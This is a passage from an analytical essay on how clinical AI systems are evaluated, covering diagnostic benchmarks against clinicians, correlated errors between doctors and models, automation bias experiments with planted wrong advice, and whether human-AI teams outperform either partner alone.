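The emergency admissions are closer to everyday hospital work. The second dataset published with *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) comes from anonymised hospital records and resembles discharge summaries. The system's lead was smaller on the emergency cases, at 33 points, mainly because the doctors did much better than they had on the journal's puzzles. But a discharge summary is written at the end of a stay, when the hospital team usually knows the diagnosis, so it may emphasise findings that point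 to the answer. Because all these patients had been admitted to hospital, the rate of false alarms in healthy people is still unknown.

The two versions together are strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than individual generalists at diagnosing difficult cases from written information. Its 47-point lead over doctors who could use references is too large to be due to chance. However, the fourfold ratio was partly due to the rules, and readers would have overestimated the advantage if the developer had published only that figure.

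### One clinician per case

Doctronic, a company whose AI system is part of a pilot in Utah, compared its system with clinicians on 500 telehealth encounters, using one clinician's record per visit. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of encounters, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%.

Unlike the journal cases, these encounters represent the everyday problems people bring to a telehealth service. The results suggest that the system usually reached the same conclusions as the service's clinicians, but they don't show how often either was right. A match of 81% could mean that both are right for 90% of patients and make unrelated errors, or that one is always right and the other is wrong for 19%.

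With one record per patient, we can't distinguish the system's mistakes from normal variation between clinicians. A second clinician's opinion on the same encounters would have helped. If two clinicians also matched on about 81% of patients, the system would seem to differ from clinicians no more than they differ from each other, but if they matched on 95%, the system would be an outlier and its extra disagreements would need explaining.

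The 99.2% alignment between treatment plans also needs careful interpretation. The diagnoses differed in about 95 encounters, but the plans failed to align in only about four, so at least 91 patients had aligned plans despite different diagnoses. This may be harmless, since a cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and painkillers. It could also mean that almost any two reasonable plans would have counted as aligned. The researchers could check this by pairing the system's plan for one patient with a clinician's plan for a different patient who had a similar complaint. If most of those pairs also counted as aligned, the 99.2% would be weak evidence that the system and the clinicians agreed on how to treat each patient.

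Experts then reviewed only the encounters in which the system and the clinician differed, so errors both made could still count as successes. Even if experts had checked all 500 plans and found every one safe, the true rate of unsafe plans could be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three.

The human baseline in *DoC* (2026) is even smaller, consisting of one clinician with emergency medical technician certification. The DoC system follows a conversation during an emergency call-out and decides when it has enough information to commit to a diagnosis. The clinician did the same for 60 conversations, reading each transcript in stages and either deferring or choosing a diagnosis. After 30% of the conversation, DoC was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. By the end, DoC was right in 80.0% and the clinician in 90.0%.

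These gaps amount to five conversations at the early stage and six at the end. In the Boston study, two senior doctors at the same hospital differed by four to seven patients out of 76, or five to nine percentage points. Another clinician could easily have scored the same as DoC at either stage. The researchers suggest that model predictions could help clinicians early in a call, which is reasonable to test further. But the study can't show that DoC is better than emergency clinicians at the early stage, because it includes only one.

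Using a single clinician also makes it impossible to tell whether the reference standard is sound. The clinician's final diagnosis differed from the reference in six cases, and the researchers suggest that some clinical information was never spoken aloud or was missing from the simulated scenario. Independent diagnoses from a second clinician would have pointed to faulty labels if they matched the first clinician's, or to a mistake by the first clinician if they matched the reference.

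The same clinician then rated the system's decisions as helpful, neutral or harmful, this time with the reference diagnoses visible. Any unusual habit of this clinician therefore affects both the human baseline and the ratings of the system. For example, a clinician who dislikes committing early would set a slower baseline and rate the system's early commitments more harshly.

### When a small baseline is enough

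Comparing an AI with a small group of experts can be enough if the gap is large and doesn't depend on any one expert. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that conducts hearing consultations in Chinese or English. The system and 17 practising audiologists interviewed the same simulated patients, played by a language model. Two of four other audiologists scored each transcript on 21 items without knowing who had conducted the consultation. The system averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.96 for the audiologists, and scored higher in all 58 cases.

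The raters agreed only moderately, with an ICC of 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two. To check whether one unusual rater had produced the result, Li and colleagues removed each rater's scores in turn and recalculated the system's average lead from the other three. The lead was 1.35 points with all four raters and stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 whichever one they removed.

All the raters put the system ahead of the audiologist, but their estimates of its lead ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points. In 115 pairs, the same rater scored both the system and the audiologist on the same case. The system scored higher in 107 of them, tied in three and scored lower in five. More raters would give a better estimate of the lead, but they would be unlikely to reverse it unless they valued quite different things.

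The 17 audiologists are also more informative than the two Boston physicians. All 17 scored below the system on every matched case. If more than about 16% of comparable audiologists could beat it, the chance that 17 picked at random would all lose is under 5%. The equivalent limit for two doctors was about 78%. The 16% limit assumes that the volunteers were typical of audiologists and that the test was fair to them.

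The same check shows how much the other studies' results depend on individual clinicians. Without Physician 2, the model's lead in the Boston study shrinks to two patients at admission but is still nine at triage. The triage result is therefore more robust, although two doctors are still very few. *DoC* had only one clinician, so leaving that person out would leave no baseline.

A result can also be stable overall but fragile in a subgroup. The system led by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but part of that difference came from one rater, who gave the system its largest lead and scored only Chinese consultations. Without that rater, the lead in Chinese fell to about 1.3. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether this rater was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or noticed faults that others missed.

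Leaving out one rater at a time can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, and this study may have one because the system prepared using the same 21 items that the human raters later scored. In 73 training cases, it held a consultation, received an automated score on those items, and turned the lessons into rules for later consultations. Some of these rules correspond directly to scored items, such as checking the patient's understanding and acknowledging emotions. The system's biggest leads were in helping patients act on written plans (1.92 points) and making decisions together (1.72). Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say that blinding the raters does not resolve it.

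Familiarity with the scoring guide may not explain all of the system's lead. The system passed an average of 6.46 of the seven yes-or-no safety items, and the audiologists passed 5.39. Both raters judged that 17 of the audiologists' consultations and one of the system's had failed to escalate appropriately. However, the system and the audiologists did not differ significantly in how often they made things up, and Li and colleagues rightly warn against treating that as equivalence.

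They also reviewed the 19 rules the system had used and found several that clinicians would need to revise before using the system with patients. One stops the system from urgently referring a patient again for a new or sudden symptom that a specialist has already assessed, even if it has since got worse. This could conflict with a guideline that recommends offering steroid injections through the eardrum to patients who haven't fully recovered from sudden hearing loss after two to six weeks. Another rule has the system list anxiety and depression as diagnoses when questionnaire scores are high, but gives no instruction for a patient who reports thoughts of self-harm. Both rules were in force when the system scored higher in all 58 cases.

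## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Head-to-head tests report how often each side is wrong, but rarely whether both are wrong about the same patients. Without that, equal error rates say little about how much protection a second opinion gives. If a doctor and a model have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

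The first term is the share of cases both would get wrong if their errors were unrelated, and the second is the effect of overlap. For two readers who each err 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the doctor's errors that the model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A developer could claim that the model in any row is as good as a clinician, but the model in the bottom row is useless as a second opinion.

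Errors can overlap even if the readers have no flaw in common. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each reader gets 55% of those and 5% of the rest wrong, for an overall error rate of 10%. Even if the two readers' errors are unrelated among the hard cases and among the easy ones, both will be wrong on 3.25% of all cases, because both are more likely to fail on the hard ones (*r* = 0.25). *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment that found such an overlap in software. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

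Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to count four kinds of case before it adopts a model: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so joint failures are about twice as common as expected, even though the correlation is only 0.10. They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors.

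That ratio is a poor basis for rejection because the number and severity of joint failures matter more. The model in the example is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. A much better model that erred in only 10 cases, five of them shared, would have a ratio above five, even though it would produce a third as many joint failures. The rule also needs a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with unrelated errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

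### Doctors and models on the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off 49% of their lists, and the models left it off 34% to 54% of theirs, depending on the model. When a model missed the diagnosis, a physician also missed it 62% to 70% of the time, compared with 49% of cases overall, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. The best model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in roughly 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were unrelated.

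This still left plenty of errors for one side to correct. Zöller and colleagues merged the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to sources that had done well on other cases. Adding one physician improved every model, and adding even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. (Some of the physicians' misses may only reflect short lists, because the researchers asked the models for five diagnoses and physicians could stop at one.)

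The models helped groups of doctors less than they helped individual doctors. They listed 31% to 51% of the diagnoses that a single doctor missed, but only 17% to 32% of those that a group of five missed. Pooling doctors' diagnoses removes many individual mistakes, and the cases that remain are probably harder for everyone.

Zöller and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4. The Polish-language study *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* tested Doctorina and four newer models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. All five AI systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight of 150 cases. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 0.15. In seven of the eight cases, every physician who saw the case was also wrong, although physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall.

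Those cases may have misled everyone, or their reference diagnoses may be wrong. The cases were synthetic, and Doctorina's developer ran the study. If a reference diagnosis is wrong, an apparent shared error could be a shared correct answer, so it would be worth having outside physicians re-examine the eight cases.

People and AI systems also find the same cases difficult in other fields. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. It took cases where one person disagreed with the AI and examined what a second person, who had seen neither answer, would choose. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person disagreed with it only 47% of the time, even though the first person had got the case right.

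People and models can overlap only slightly in their mistakes, at least when reading images. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on breast cancers that a pair of radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening. The models detected 83% and 80% of these cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those the radiologists had not overlooked. The models did worse on lesions that radiologists found hard to locate.

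### Models compared with one another

A second opinion from another model is cheaper than one from a doctor, but it may be less independent. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

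These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both fail. The random baseline is also calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. Models with nothing else in common could choose the same wrong option because it is more plausible than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error.

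Still, this does not easily explain every result. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a relationship between the two. A hospital that buys models from two companies therefore can't assume that their answers are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

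Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The same pairwise figures are compatible with different rates of total failure. Suppose three models each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases,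 and every pair shares 20 of them. All three fail together 20 times if the pairs share the same 20 errors, but never if each pair shares a separate 20.

With only 17 such problems, Chen's estimate is uncertain (95% interval: 3.0% to 8.1%). The grading was automated, so a problem with a wrong answer key would also count as one that all 67 models failed.

*LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical advice, compares the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and describes the overlap between models as low. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on either, is 0.24. For two lists of 100, however, that means about 39 cases appear on both. Chance would produce that much overlap only if the benchmark had about 260 cases, so in a larger benchmark this would be evidence that the models find the same cases difficult.

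### Where shared errors come from

A doctor and a model may make the same mistake because the information they are given is misleading. If a referral letter leaves out a drug the patient is taking, neither can recognise its side effects from the letter.

Models also learn from what doctors write, including the mistakes. *Same child, different risk* cites research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine. A doctor who had learned the same claims would be a poor check on such a model.

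Models' reasoning errors can resemble doctors' too. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined 1,008 diagnostic attempts and found reasoning errors in 89. The most common were stopping the search too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon and clinging to a first impression. But the error categories came from research on clinicians, so the errors were likely to look like clinicians' errors. Amoei and colleagues also note that the same label can cover different causes. A doctor may fix on a first impression of the patient, while a model may be swayed by the order of information in its instructions. These causes may lead to errors on different patients. Fatigue also contributes to doctors' errors but doesn't affect models.

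*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests further reasons for models to make the same mistakes: overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of a common bias than they appear, because two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. They would miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction.

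### Omissions, harmful advice and severity

Counting shared errors doesn't show how serious they are, since a forgotten leaflet counts as much as a missed heart attack. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates errors by kind and severity. It uses 100 cases based on messages in which primary-care doctors asked specialists at Stanford for advice, plus 1,000 variants. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error is classed as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. In the overall score, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one and three times as much as a moderate one.

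The 2026 revision of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Withholding a system can also cause harm, but doing nothing is a weak baseline because it omits every necessary action.

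These percentages also don't predict how many patients would be harmed, because they are calculated as if a clinician followed the advice and did nothing more. The automated grader was strict, often marking an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, so the problem is more the demand for completeness than careless grading.

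Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each. They could use ordinary references for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. Access to AI raised their scores, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. If the physicians had added every suggestion GPT-5.4 made during their chats, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's advice. The physicians and GPT-5.4 had each included useful actions that the other left out, but physicians often didn't add the ones GPT-5.4 suggested.

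Following every suggestion from either a doctor or a model reduces omissions but can increase errors of commission. Suppose each omits a necessary action in 10% of cases and recommends a harmful one in 2%, and their errors are unrelated. If the clinic does everything that either suggests, omissions fall to 1% but harmful actions rise to almost 4%. If it does only what both suggest, harmful actions nearly disappear but omissions rise to 19%. In cases like those in NOHARM, where omissions cause most of the severe errors, it makes sense to add the model's suggestions to the doctor's, as long as someone checks them for harm.

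### One error repeated many times

The severity and frequency of errors also don't show how errors are distributed across patients. Imagine 1,000 patients with an unusual form of a disease, each seeing a different doctor. If every doctor independently has a 10% chance of missing it, about 100 patients will go undiagnosed, and the number will rarely exceed 120. Now suppose that one model sees all 1,000, and that it has a 10% chance of missing every case and a 90% chance of missing none. The expected number of misses is still 100, but the actual number will be zero or 1,000.

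A single model's repeated error should be easier to find and correct than the same error made by many doctors. A doctor may see this form of the disease only once, and the doctors' 100 misses would be scattered across many clinics' records. The model's developer could find all 1,000 of its misses in one set of logs and correct the error with one update, whereas correcting the doctors would mean retraining thousands of people.

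How quickly people notice an error depends on what kind it is. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care. The system recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted its threshold at each service, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could do this without knowing who had cancer. Extra missed cancers could go unnoticed for much longer, since women in Britain are normally screened every three years.

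The contrast between scattered and repeated errors is a matter of degree. When unaided readers in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, voted on each case, their accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. A model's errors can also vary between runs. Two runs of Doctorina both produced a valid diagnosis in 143 cases, and in 17 of those only one run matched the reference.

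Using different models in different places spreads the risk only if their errors differ. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas 0.3% would have got none if the models' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But the result suggests that a patient who seeks a second opinion at another clinic might get the same mistake from a different model.

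### A second reader or a replacement

In breast screening, an AI system that detects about as many cancers as a radiologist may still be less useful as one of two readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system detected 83.6% of cancers as first reader and radiologists detected 84.3%. A radiologist then read each case second and made the final decision. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The AI and the second radiologist may have missed more of the same cancers than two radiologists did, or the second radiologist may have responded differently to an AI's reading.

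Kelly and colleagues used almost 116,000 past mammograms to simulate replacing one of two human readers with Google's AI system. The human and AI pair found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had found. Most of the cancers in both groups were high-risk (215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40). This is a large net gain, but the AI did not catch everything the second human reader had caught. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which may have made the human pair less independent than the human and AI pair.

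In that simulation, the system replaced the human second reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists still read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI can send high-risk cases to their consensus meeting. This should preserve most of what the second radiologist contributes, but it saves no reading time and adds cases to discuss.

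Complementary errors can make even a model that is worse than the clinician useful, if someone settles their disagreements well enough. An adjudicator reduces the clinician's error rate only by settling more than this share of disagreements correctly:

only the model wrong / (only the model wrong + only the clinician wrong)

The next table gives errors per 100 cases. In the last two rows, the clinician errs 10% of the time and the model 20%.

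| Example | Both wrong | Only clinician wrong | Only model wrong | Adjudicator must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoei and colleagues' example | 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| Weaker model, unrelated errors | 2 | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| Weaker model, correlation of 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 86% |

If a clinician errs on 10% of cases and a model on 20%, replacing the clinician with the model would double the error rate. Using the model as a second reader, with an adjudicator who settles 80% of disagreements correctly, would instead cut the error rate from 10% to 7.2% if the clinician's and model's errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error rate would rise slightly, to 10.8%.

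Releasing a model as a second reader but not as a replacement is therefore justified when it makes too many errors, or too severe ones, to work unchecked, but gets right many of the cases that clinicians get seriously wrong. The clinic must also be able to settle disagreements reliably and handle the extra false alarms. Another person's opinion may not be reliable enough to settle disagreements. If the adjudicator did only as well as the second person in Berger and colleagues' datasets, the weaker model with unrelated errors would raise the error rate to 13.9%. A further test could work better, because it adds information that neither reader had.

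The clinician and the model also have to reach their answers separately. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of 58 cases. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. An audit that tests the model alone would miss this effect. A later version may fail on different patients, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit after every significant update.

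## Experiments with people who work alongside AI

A second opinion from an AI system helps only if the people who receive it can tell when it is wrong. Clinicians often see the system's answer before they have formed their own, and it can change what they look at and how much thought they give the case. Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits before it reached hospitals.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it is usually right. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning light makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a fire because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, says autopilots failed to eliminate crashes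 partly because pilots became complacent. It also cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both problems to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks and one reliable system will focus on the tasks that seem to need attention. If they stop looking at the information behind the system's output, they can't notice when the two conflict. Even if they look, they may not think about the information enough to understand what it means. Because the system is usually right, they seldom face consequences for this, so they check even less. If this explanation is correct, people will become less likely to catch a system's errors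 as those errors become rarer. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices.

Readers' eye movements in a breast screening experiment fit this explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the experiment, in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have taken the AI's failure to flag a cancer as a sign that there was little to find. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and a test set with unusually many AI errors.

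### Planting wrong advice

To measure automation bias, researchers mix wrong advice in with right advice and compare people's decisions with the ones they make unaided on the same cases. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

The best-known experiment in medicine lacked that comparison. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

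| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a test with only correct advice would have shown little effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

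Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not measured the radiologists' performance without AI. If the inexperienced group would have rated half of the 12 images correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. If they would have rated 80% correctly, it lowered their accuracy by about 60 points. The outcome measure was also strict, because choosing category 5 instead of 4 counted as wrong even though both normally lead to a biopsy. No patient's care depended on the answers, and Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40. The high error rate exaggerates how often readers would go wrong in practice, but not necessarily how they respond to each wrong suggestion. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, readers might be less alert to errors in a system that made fewer of them.

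A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Experts may find a false mark easier to resist than a false category, because a mark shows them where to look. But with only about three readers in each group, the difference between this result and Dratsch's could also be due to chance.

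Doctors are also vulnerable to wrong advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with optional diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with planted errors for three of the six cases.

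The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 73.3%, an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% interval: 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably closer to 28 points, assuming the two groups did equally well on the rest. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. However, the study had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice that the others missed rather than from harm done by the errors.

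In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians read nine cases of sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, they read two of the cases without AI, which provided a baseline. Compared with that baseline, a standard AI model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). The biased advice therefore made clinicians less accurate, rather than only failing to help them.

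The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations did not help clinicians recover from a biased model's errors, even when they showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to realize that the highlighted feature may make the whole prediction worthless. The clinician may instead take the explanation as a sign that the system has examined the patient carefully.

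People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. For safety, the relevant comparison is therefore sometimes between bad advice from an AI system and bad advice from a colleague, rather than between bad advice and none.

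### A trial with almost no harm

One recent trial seems to contradict these experiments. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI system's answer, four weeks apart and in randomized order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Pathologists who were right without the AI adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 of 5,264 pairs of readings (0.2%).

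But the pathologists were not especially good at recognizing wrong advice. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those (77.5%) and the right answer in 26 (21.7%). Similarly, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right 19.8% of the time when the advice they received was wrong.

The 0.2% figure is so low mainly because the AI was wrong in just 2.3% of readings, compared with 30% of the 40 test images in Dratsch's experiment. In addition, 81 of the 93 wrong answers that matched the AI's came from pathologists who had also been wrong without AI, so the advice had not led them away from a correct diagnosis. The AI was mostly wrong on cases that the pathologists also found hard. The published counts show that they were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong. They switched to the AI's wrong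 answer in 12 of those 39 or fewer readings, which is at least 31%. A few might have changed their answer on a second reading anyway, since pathologists do not always give the same diagnosis when they reread a case.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. They reported a rate of 7% and cite rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. These rates are useful for estimating harm from a particular system on particular cases, but they depend on both the system's accuracy and the users' ability to resist its errors. A developer can lower the rate by improving the system, even if users are as likely as before to accept each remaining error.

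To separate the two, let *q* be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong. The error rate of people using it is then:

team error = (1 − *q*) × error rate with right advice + *q* × error rate with wrong advice

In the lung trial, the published totals imply that the pathologists were wrong in about 6.7% of readings when the AI was right, and they were wrong in 78.3% when it was wrong. With *q* at 2.3%, the team's error rate is 0.977 × 6.7% + 0.023 × 78.3%, or 8.3%, which matches the reported accuracy of 91.7%. The next table shows what would happen if the AI were wrong more often but the pathologists' error rates after right and wrong advice stayed the same.

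| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Team errors with right advice | Team errors with wrong advice | Total team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in the trial | 6.5% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| 14% | 5.7% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| 30%, as in Dratsch's test images | 4.7% | 23.5% | 28.2% |

The pathologists' error rate without AI was 16.8%. If they kept responding to the AI in the same way, it would stop being useful once it was wrong in about 14% of cases. If it were wrong in 30% of cases, it would increase their errors by two-thirds. They would probably become more suspicious of it, but perhaps not immediately, particularly if it had worked well before a software update or a change in the patients. All eight pathologists worked at a hospital that had also supplied slides for the system's development, so the system may be less accurate elsewhere. An error rate from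 one hospital is not enough to show that doctors using the AI will be safe at another.

### Whether teams beat the better partner

In the lung trial, pathologists made more errors by not taking the AI's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. They gave a wrong answer about 343 times when the AI was right, and corrected it 26 times when it was wrong. Over the same 5,264 readings, the pathologists made about 437 errors with the AI and 884 without it, while the AI alone would have made 120.

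A team does better than its AI system alone only if the people in it correct more errors than they add. To show complementarity, the team must also do better than the people alone. If the pathologists' behaviour stayed the same, their team would not meet both conditions at any AI error rate (*q* in the formula). At low error rates, the pathologists would overturn too many of the AI's right answers, and at high ones they would accept too many of its wrong answers. At an error rate of 15% or 16%, the team would do worse than either the AI or the pathologists alone.

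*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice about it. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

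The best-known trial with a language model shows that doctors may gain little from access to one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4, 74% without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was two points, with a 95% interval from four points worse to eight points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

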